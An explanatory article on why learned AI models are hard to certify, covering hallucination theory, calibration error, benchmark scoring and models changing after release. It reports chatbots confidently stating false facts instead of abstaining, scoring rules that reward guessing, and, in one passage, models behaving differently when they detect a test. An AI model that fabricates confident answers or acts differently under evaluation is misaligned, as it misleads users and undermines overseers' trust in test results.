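# Why AI models that learn from data are hard to certify as trustworthy: hallucination, overconfidence and learning after release

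## What a statistical model is and what a measurement of one assumes

A statistical model is a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are statistical models, and so are many programs that read medical scans or filter spam. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, gives two reasons why testing them differs from testing ordinary software. The tester has to examine the data as well as the program, and the model may respond differently after taking in new data. Nobody can tell from the code which questions will produce a mistake, so testers have to ask a sample of questions, count the errors, and argue that the error rate will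 hold for other questions on other days.

A chatbot's voter guide shows what such an error looks like. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six popular chatbots for The Washington Post before the US midterm elections, requesting guides for addresses in every county in the country. The guide from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for an address in Wyoming had the layout a voter would expect. It included the words "Here's what I can confirm", followed by a US Senate race between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Both were real candidates, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

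### How developers fit a language model to text

Pretraining, the first training stage, starts from a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating language models, write the quantity that training pushes down as

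L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and T is the length of the text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside the network, so that L falls a little. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

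That formula does not take account of truth, so a false sentence in the training text changes the weights in the same way as a true one. Training produces a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as an approximation to the probability distribution of the training text. To answer a question, the program draws a continuation from that distribution, usually with some randomness. This recovers many facts, since "Paris" is by far the likeliest continuation of "The capital of France is". But the model has no list of checked facts, and where the training text gave less guidance, the probability is spread over several continuations that all sound right. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. A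 developer can make the answer repeatable by always taking the likeliest token, but this does not make it more accurate.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a model which gives every string of text some positive probability will produce false ones with positive probability. This result is weak, because that probability could be one in a trillion. A stronger theorem ties the rate of falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also concede that error-free models exist. A model could answer "I don't know" to everything or recite passages from a flawless training text, but neither would approximate the distribution of language well.

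A base model continues text and is poor at following instructions, so developers put it through post-training. They fit it to sample answers and use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score highly with human raters or an automatic check. The model is still a probability distribution afterwards, but the scoring has moved it away from the distribution of the training text. Whether this makes true outputs more likely depends on the scoring. Kalai and colleagues note that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. Under that rule, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model to do well on such tests encourages guessing. They also cite several post-training methods that have reduced hallucinations, so this effect can be countered.

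The public uses AI models as parts of larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. A false answer can therefore come from a model's weights or from a page that the system fetched. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the voter-guide errors to websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

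A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Some contradict the user's prompt, as the letter count did, and others contradict the training data or the outside world, as the claim about the Wyoming Senate race did. An abstention is an answer such as "I don't know" in place of a guess.

An error rate depends on whether abstentions are included. In the voter-guide test, the chatbots failed to name a congressional district in 48% of guides, and 22% of the guides that did name one got it wrong. About 11% of all the guides therefore named a wrong district, and 41% named the right one. Both 22% and 11% are correct error rates, the first for guides that named a district and the second for all guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually named none.

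Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Testers get the confidence either by asking the model for a percentage or by computing it from the probabilities the model assigns to its answer, and the two numbers need not match. Overconfidence is confidence higher than the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts n answers into groups of similar confidence and computes

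ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ the share of them that are right and confₘ their average confidence.

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, or 20 points. If it then gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is zero. Each group counts for half, so the ECE over all 200 answers drops to 10 points, although the answers in the 90% group are exactly as overconfident as before.

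A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a base model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible strings is perfectly calibrated by their measure, although it has learned nothing about the language. Sampling noise also makes the measurement uncertain. With 70 right answers out of 100 independent questions, the underlying share could reasonably lie between 61% and 79%, which puts the true gap in the example between 11 and 29 points.

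### What an error rate assumes

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, set out how the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria audits statistical models. They start from the textbook definition of a model's risk, which in compact form is

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p

Here f is the model, x a question, y the right answer, p the population that questions and answers come from, and L the penalty for a wrong answer. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the error rate. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because p includes questions that users haven't asked yet, so testers average L over a sample. This average is a fair estimate if f stays the same, the sample is drawn independently from p, and the testers know y. The TÜV Austria scheme therefore requires a precise statistical definition of the domain where the system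 will be used, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain. A developer can meet these requirements for software that sorts one kind of scan. For a general chatbot, p covers whatever people type, which seems hard to define precisely.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, had difficulty meeting the assumption of a fixed model. From February 2026 it asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims circulating online, and in five months it recorded 39 major errors. This count cannot be converted to a rate without the number of questions asked. Full Fact used the companies' interface for software developers, could not tell which versions the public was getting, and did not specify a particular model for ChatGPT 5 or Grok 4. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its own retest on the Gemini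 website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The objection about versions is fair. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when debunking articles were already online for Gemini to find, so the retest does not show what users saw in the first hours of a rumour.

Other changes to f are larger. The relation between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy changed after reinforcement learning. OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025 without changing its name, and hospitals use software that its makers alter after a regulator has approved it. Even a model with frozen weights can give different answers to the same question, so the benchmark Humanity's First Exam distinguishes between answering correctly once and answering correctly every time.

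A mismatch between test questions and real use can make a test result just as misleading, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 5% of common questions and 40% of rare ones. A test with nine common questions for every rare one gives an error rate of 8.5%, but users who ask the two kinds equally often will see an error rate of 22.5%. The same problem arises with rare birthdays and with AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark whose results hold for the topics and difficulty its makers chose. It also arises when people describe their symptoms to a chatbot in words no examiner would use, and when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training records. Results can also depend on the language of the questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 chatbot answers about the midterms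 and finds significant gaps between responses to English and Spanish questions.

Failures of independence are harder to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, and notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. If a model behaves differently under test, its results are a sample from the wrong population, however carefully the examiners chose the questions.

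The easiest of these conditions to take for granted is that the right answers are known. The Post's reporters could check a guide against the ballot, but Full Fact had to establish the truth itself, sometimes while a news story was still breaking. When the software company Cursor trains its coding model on what users do with the output, it uses their reactions as y, even though users can accept bad code. The problem is harder for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they disclose, because outsiders seldom have the facts that would show a disclosure to be incomplete.

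### Four things called learning in deployment

When people say that a chatbot "learns" from its users, they may mean any of four processes, each with different consequences for an old test result. There are no good figures on how common each process is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited public knowledge of how companies develop and deploy most advanced models, so the estimates here are rough.

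In the most literal sense of learning after release, the developer updates the model's weights using data from its use. Developers often do this slowly, by collecting feedback and including it in later rounds of fine-tuning. Fast updates are rare among large models, though Cursor retrains its Composer model every few hours. According to Chen and colleagues, this rarity is partly because repeating pretraining is too expensive to do often, and smaller updates risk catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. A good score on the new tasks is therefore no evidence that the model still performs as well on the old ones.

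Much more often, the developer releases a new version under an old name. It trains or adjusts the model in private and then switches it in, while the user sees the same interface. The model need not learn during use, and its weights stay fixed between switches. Companies may also change other parts of the system. After The Post contacted them, OpenAI and Amazon appeared to alter how their chatbots responded to voter-guide requests, and Amazon said it had paused Alexa's ability to make such guides. The companies could have made these changes without altering the weights.

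Stored memory does not change a model's weights. The system saves notes about a user or a task and adds them to the model's input later, which is now standard in AI agents and common in chat products. Web search also changes the input without changing the weights. After Full Fact published its articles, Grok and one Gemini model used them to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, while two other Gemini models kept giving incorrect information. Grok also dropped a false quotation that it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. A tester who repeats a question to a model with web search is therefore measuring both the weights and the current state of the web.

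Finally, a developer may retrain on data that the model has influenced. Developers commonly do this on purpose when they make synthetic training data with AI, or when they use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is probably common by accident too, though that is far harder to measure. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district after citing a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. That error came from search rather than retraining, but anyone who collects web text for the next round of pretraining can pick up the same page.

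### Usability and transparency

Buyers and regulators also ask whether people can use a system and whether outsiders can inspect it. The international standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a system "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness covers how accurately and completely people reach the goal. Efficiency covers the time, effort, money and materials they use. Satisfaction covers their physical, cognitive and emotional responses. ISO confirmed the standard in 2023, and it remains current.

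Usability is an outcome of use. The standard adds that it "is not an attribute of a product", so two people with the same chatbot can get different results. Most of the voter guides warned that they might be wrong or pointed to an official lookup tool, often underneath a long and partly incorrect list. A voter who scrolled down and followed the pointer could learn what was on the ballot, while one who stopped at the list might not, even though the model's weights were the same for both. Moving the warning to the top could change the system's usability without retraining the model.

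Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about how a system was made, how it works and how it behaves. Much of this information is not in the weights, so a company can publish every weight and still withhold what it trained the model on and which tests the model failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure, but warns that low transparency makes independent study harder. Whether an explanation is acceptable also depends on who receives it. Adel and colleagues describe two clinicians who receive the same explanation of an automated diagnosis, which one finds sound and the other unacceptable. The diagnosis itself is easier to check, because it is either correct or incorrect.

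## Why a model trained to imitate text gets rare birthdays wrong

On 11 May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three attempts the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o said it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. A DeepSeek model gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and a Llama model gave another, from MIT in 2007. The correct title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, and Kalai completed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

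GPT-4o gave the right field, the right university and almost the right year. A model can get that close using patterns, since a computer scientist who works on learning theory probably wrote a dissertation about it. But it can't infer the exact title from patterns, and a birthday is even harder to infer because other facts about a person hardly narrow down the date.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will get many such facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their argument is about the model's fixed weights at the end of pretraining, so it does not depend on later updates or learning from users.

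### From writing statements to judging them

The argument begins with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than answering questions. Kalai and colleagues call this task Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Let p(x) be the probability of statement x in the source of the training text, and p̂(x) the probability the model assigns to x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to statements in E.

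The Is-It-Valid test is an equal mix of statements from the training source and errors picked uniformly from E. The language model can take this test without further training. If p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Writing err_iiv for the share of wrong judgments, the result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

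Here δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements above the threshold. It measures the difference between how often the model produces a statement from A and how often the training source does.

The proof treats wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements separately. A false statement that passes the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Now suppose that rejected true statements make up 30% of the training source. The model then has to put 30% of its own probability, give or take δ, on statements at or below the threshold. At most |V| of those statements are true, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability and the rest goes to false ones.

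If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

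### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound does not constrain a model whose δ is large enough. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 because the training text rarely contains that reply. This brings the right-hand side down to zero or below.

Pretraining should reduce δ, the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements in A, p̂(A), and the probability the training source gives them, p(A). Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale all its probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the pretraining loss L with respect to s is p̂(A) − p(A), and the size of that slope is δ. If the model puts 70% of its probability on A and the training source only 60%, setting s slightly below 1 will lower the loss. Once training has settled at a minimum, no such change can lower the loss, so δ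 should be near zero.

This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum. Both assumptions seem mild for a large model. The requirement is also weaker than good overall calibration because it applies at a single threshold, whereas expected calibration error covers all levels of confidence. The requirement holds only for the base model, and reinforcement learning can undo it, as happened with GPT-4.

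### The Good–Turing estimate

The classifier will do badly on facts missing from the training text, so we need to estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a sample of N draws, the probability that the next draw will be something new is roughly the share of draws that appeared exactly once. This works because a draw picked at random from the sample is absent from the other draws exactly when it appeared once, so that share measures how often a draw is new compared with the rest of the sample.

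Suppose a training text has 1,000 birthday statements. 800 repeat the birthdays of a few celebrities, and the other 200 are about people who each appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about people who appear only once, is 200/1,000, or 0.20. So about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text.

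The theorem's unavoidable errors are about people missing from the training data, not the 200 singletons, whose birthdays a model could memorise. The singletons matter because their number indicates how many people are missing.

The estimate is accurate even for modest samples. The supplement to the 2026 Nature version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes a guarantee that, with 99% probability, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42 √(ln 400 / N) of the true missing share. This margin is about 6 percentage points for 10,000 draws and 0.06 points for 100 million.

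### The arbitrary-facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues combine the two results for what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, picked uniformly at random from a list and independently of every other answer. The training text either gives that answer, in a fixed wording, or abstains. Test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. Then, for any training method, with at least 99% probability,

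err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples.

The central step of the proof is to treat the answers to the missing questions as if they were picked at random after training. This changes nothing, because the training program never saw those answers. By then the classifier has already marked every candidate date as valid or invalid, so whatever its marks were, on average it gets half of the test's weight on those questions wrong. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about the missing share, which is about sr.

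With a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates per person, 2/min|E| is 0.005. The sampling term depends heavily on N.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |

With 100 million training examples, a well-calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it places no limit on the error rate, and it only becomes positive at around 330,000. A negative bound does not mean that small training sets are safer. The Good–Turing estimate is already accurate to about 6 percentage points at 10,000 examples, so most of the 90-point allowance subtracted in the bound comes from looseness elsewhere in the proof.

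The theorem also gives an upper bound. One calibrated model memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training source does, and otherwise guesses uniformly. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. Singletons therefore force an error rate of about 20%, but not much more, on a calibrated model in this setting.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain on a question as often as the writers of that text did, whether or not it knows the answer. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so a model that imitates them will usually write down a date.

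The error rate is an average over questions, so it will be higher for users who ask about obscure people more often than such people come up in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect it to rise further if that text contains false dates.

### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text. Their singleton rate is about zero, so the theory gives no useful lower bound on errors, and models in fact seldom get capitals wrong. Invented references to books and articles have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though few references should be singletons, since authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't contradict the theory, because errors can exceed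 a lower bound. The paper suggests that the cause could be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

An old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is an example of a poor model. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it can use only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both kinds of sentence are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted letters in DEEPSEEK for a similar reason, because it receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter first and got the right answer.

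So measuring the singleton rate of a training set would give a developer a lower bound on one kind of error, but the total error rate could be much higher.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their model produces statements without being given a question and cannot abstain. They assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another. Under these assumptions, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration, apart from small terms.

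Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using training data they built ("monofact" is their word for a singleton). They took film facts from the database IMDb, each one a line with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some lines more than others. They then trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the one before it. The models were trained on 10,000 lines, and each generated 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

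A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. Miscalibration must account for the gap, and it did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the inequality, because the coefficients linking the three quantities changed with the model and the data. Bigram models are also crude. When one generates the director, it no longer has access to the actor, so some of its false lines probably combine facts from its training data.

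If a model's hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration, making the model worse calibrated might reduce its hallucinations. Miao and Kearns tested this on T5-Small, a small language model, which they trained on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This is probably because the model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and drew less often from the uncertain cases.

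Repeating facts is not yet a reliable way to reduce hallucinations. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucinations more common, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. All four models tested were small and several years old. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start to produce the repeated facts too often. The journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who were well placed to catch a misreading of their theorem but not independent of it.

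Developers usually remove duplicate passages from training text, and Miao and Kearns argue that this can increase hallucination. Removing duplicates also makes the singleton rate harder to interpret, because Good–Turing works only on a sample that still has its repeats. If a developer deletes every repeat, all remaining facts are singletons and the rate is 100%, even though the text covers as many facts as before.

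### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the framework counts everything in the training data as true. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

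Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements missing from the training data. By assumption, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. When this ratio is small, a model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, and a model that concentrates on one will probably pick a false one. If the ratio is one in a thousand, the resulting bound implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of what the model produces beyond its training data is false. Unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, this one does not weaken as the training set grows.

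The result depends on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to sums it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also ran a test in which this assumption probably fails. They trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews, and asked a human and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be possible reviews closely followed the share that were new. But this measures whether a text sounds like a review, not whether its statements are true.

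Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption for some unseen statements. They argue that some untested scientific claims are more plausible than others, and that a discovery is an unseen statement that turns out to be true. They prove that hallucinations and discoveries occur in a fixed ratio among these more plausible claims. A model should produce one hallucination per discovery if each claim has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 10%.

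They trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The test materials were added to a public database after the training snapshot. As the singleton rate rose, both models found more of these new materials, and the same happened in a second task on DNA sequences. Hallucinations also rose in a check on gpt-oss-20b that used held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data.

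To check whether more varied data explained the result, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of distinct chemical systems at 5,000 and the number of examples at 10,000. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. When they trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one, calibration error grew with the singleton rate and discoveries no longer increased with it, which fits the theory. In the chemistry task, a singleton is a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appears in only one training example, but the model still learns something from other examples about how those elements combine. The evidence that hallucination rises with singletons comes from one model in one field, and it does not show how strong the effect is for birthdays.

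### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that every possible language model must hallucinate, which none of these results shows. Its argument uses the theory of computation instead of statistics. The paper represents the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

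The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It starts with any list of models h₀, h₁, h₂, … that a computer program could generate, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and a list of all possible inputs s₀, s₁, s₂, …. It then defines f so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s output on s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s output on s₁, and so on, which makes every model wrong on at least one input. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the proof chooses f(sᵢ) to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ, so that model hₖ is wrong on every input from sₖ onwards. One such list includes every model whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, and Xu and colleagues say that this covers all current language models.

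The proof is valid, but it does little to explain why models get birthdays wrong. It constructs f, the function that defines the correct outputs, to disagree with the models, whereas Kalai's birthday doesn't depend on what DeepSeek answers. The theorem gives no error rate, and the inputs on which a model fails may be strings that no user would type. Because each input has a single correct output, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f gives something else.

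Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a somewhat stronger one, in which every deterministic model gets infinitely many inputs wrong under the same version of the truth. They point out that an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny total probability. For example, if inputs of n characters have total probability 2⁻ⁿ, the infinitely many inputs longer than 30 characters together come up less than once in a billion questions. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and advance knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

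Suzuki and colleagues' result may require a great deal of data. It makes no assumption about patterns in the truth, so a learner cannot work out answers it has not seen, and the data must cover nearly every question that people are likely to ask. In Good–Turing terms, the missing share has to be close to zero, which is feasible for capitals but much harder for birthdays. In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, the training data come from the true distribution, and errors arise because the sample is finite. Suzuki and colleagues misread that theorem when they set it aside on the grounds that it applies when training data and the real world have different distributions.

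*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that the optimistic result assumes a closed world, where training data adequately represent the questions a model will be asked. In an open world new facts keep appearing, so no finite set of training data can guarantee correct answers about the future. This is a fair point against any promise of perfect accuracy but a weaker one about hallucination, because a model can decline to answer an unfamiliar question.

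Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Their theorem implies that this program is badly calibrated as a model of text, with a large δ, but users don't need a chatbot to abstain exactly as often as its training text does. In OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer.

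Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an abstention is an error. If abstentions count as errors, Xu and colleagues are right that no model can avoid errors on every conceivable truth. Otherwise, hallucination is avoidable in principle, but it is harder to avoid without refusing most questions. The database program never hallucinates, but it refuses so many questions that it is nearly useless. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work on this trade-off, which found that for many classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

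Abstaining can greatly reduce how often a model gives wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 2.6% of them and got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong. o4-mini also got slightly more right, 20.6% against 16.0%, so the gap in errors was not mainly due to a difference in knowledge. When told in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its errors rose to 76.7% with no change to its weights. Even when it could abstain freely, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 57% of the questions it answered.

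## How AA-Omniscience separates wrong answers from missing knowledge

On 11 November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Most benchmarks would have scored these wrong answers no lower than no answer at all.

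AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, takes points off for wrong answers. It also gives separate figures for how much a model knows and for how often it answers wrongly when it doesn't know. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so each score describes one version of a model at one setting.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Right-or-wrong marking favours a guess over "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever a model believes about the answer. If there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one would be marked correct, their chances of being right add up to at least one, so some answer must have a chance above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. A model that knows nothing about a thousand people's birthdays can expect to score about 2.7 points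 by guessing a date for each person, and to make about 997 false statements. The proof doesn't depend on where the model gets its information, so it also covers a model that searches the web and finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this marking is by listing the ten benchmarks behind four popular leaderboards in June 2025. These included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

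Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence. They note that HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, also has tests in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. The survey also doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it got slightly fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini, so developers must care about more than accuracy.

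A test of hallucination has to count false answers, and the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam also reports does not do this. A model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, has a calibration error of zero.

### Penalties and confidence targets

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as several Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect

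q − (1 − q)L

points from giving it. This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester sets t = L/(1 + L), which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the second penalty as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of 67%.) In right-or-wrong marking, the penalty and the threshold are both zero.

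A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Penalties of this kind are decades old, but in their 2026 Nature article, Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Without it, the question doesn't show whether a model should give its best guess or answer only when its confidence is very high, and a model tuned for one purpose will do badly at the other. With an open rubric, the same model can guess in an exam and abstain when errors carry a heavy penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want developers to add open rubrics to the main benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests seldom reach the leaderboards.

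To test whether this would change which methods look good, they tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and gives the first answer if they do. Otherwise it abstains. In the table, the share of wrong answers is each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
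|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

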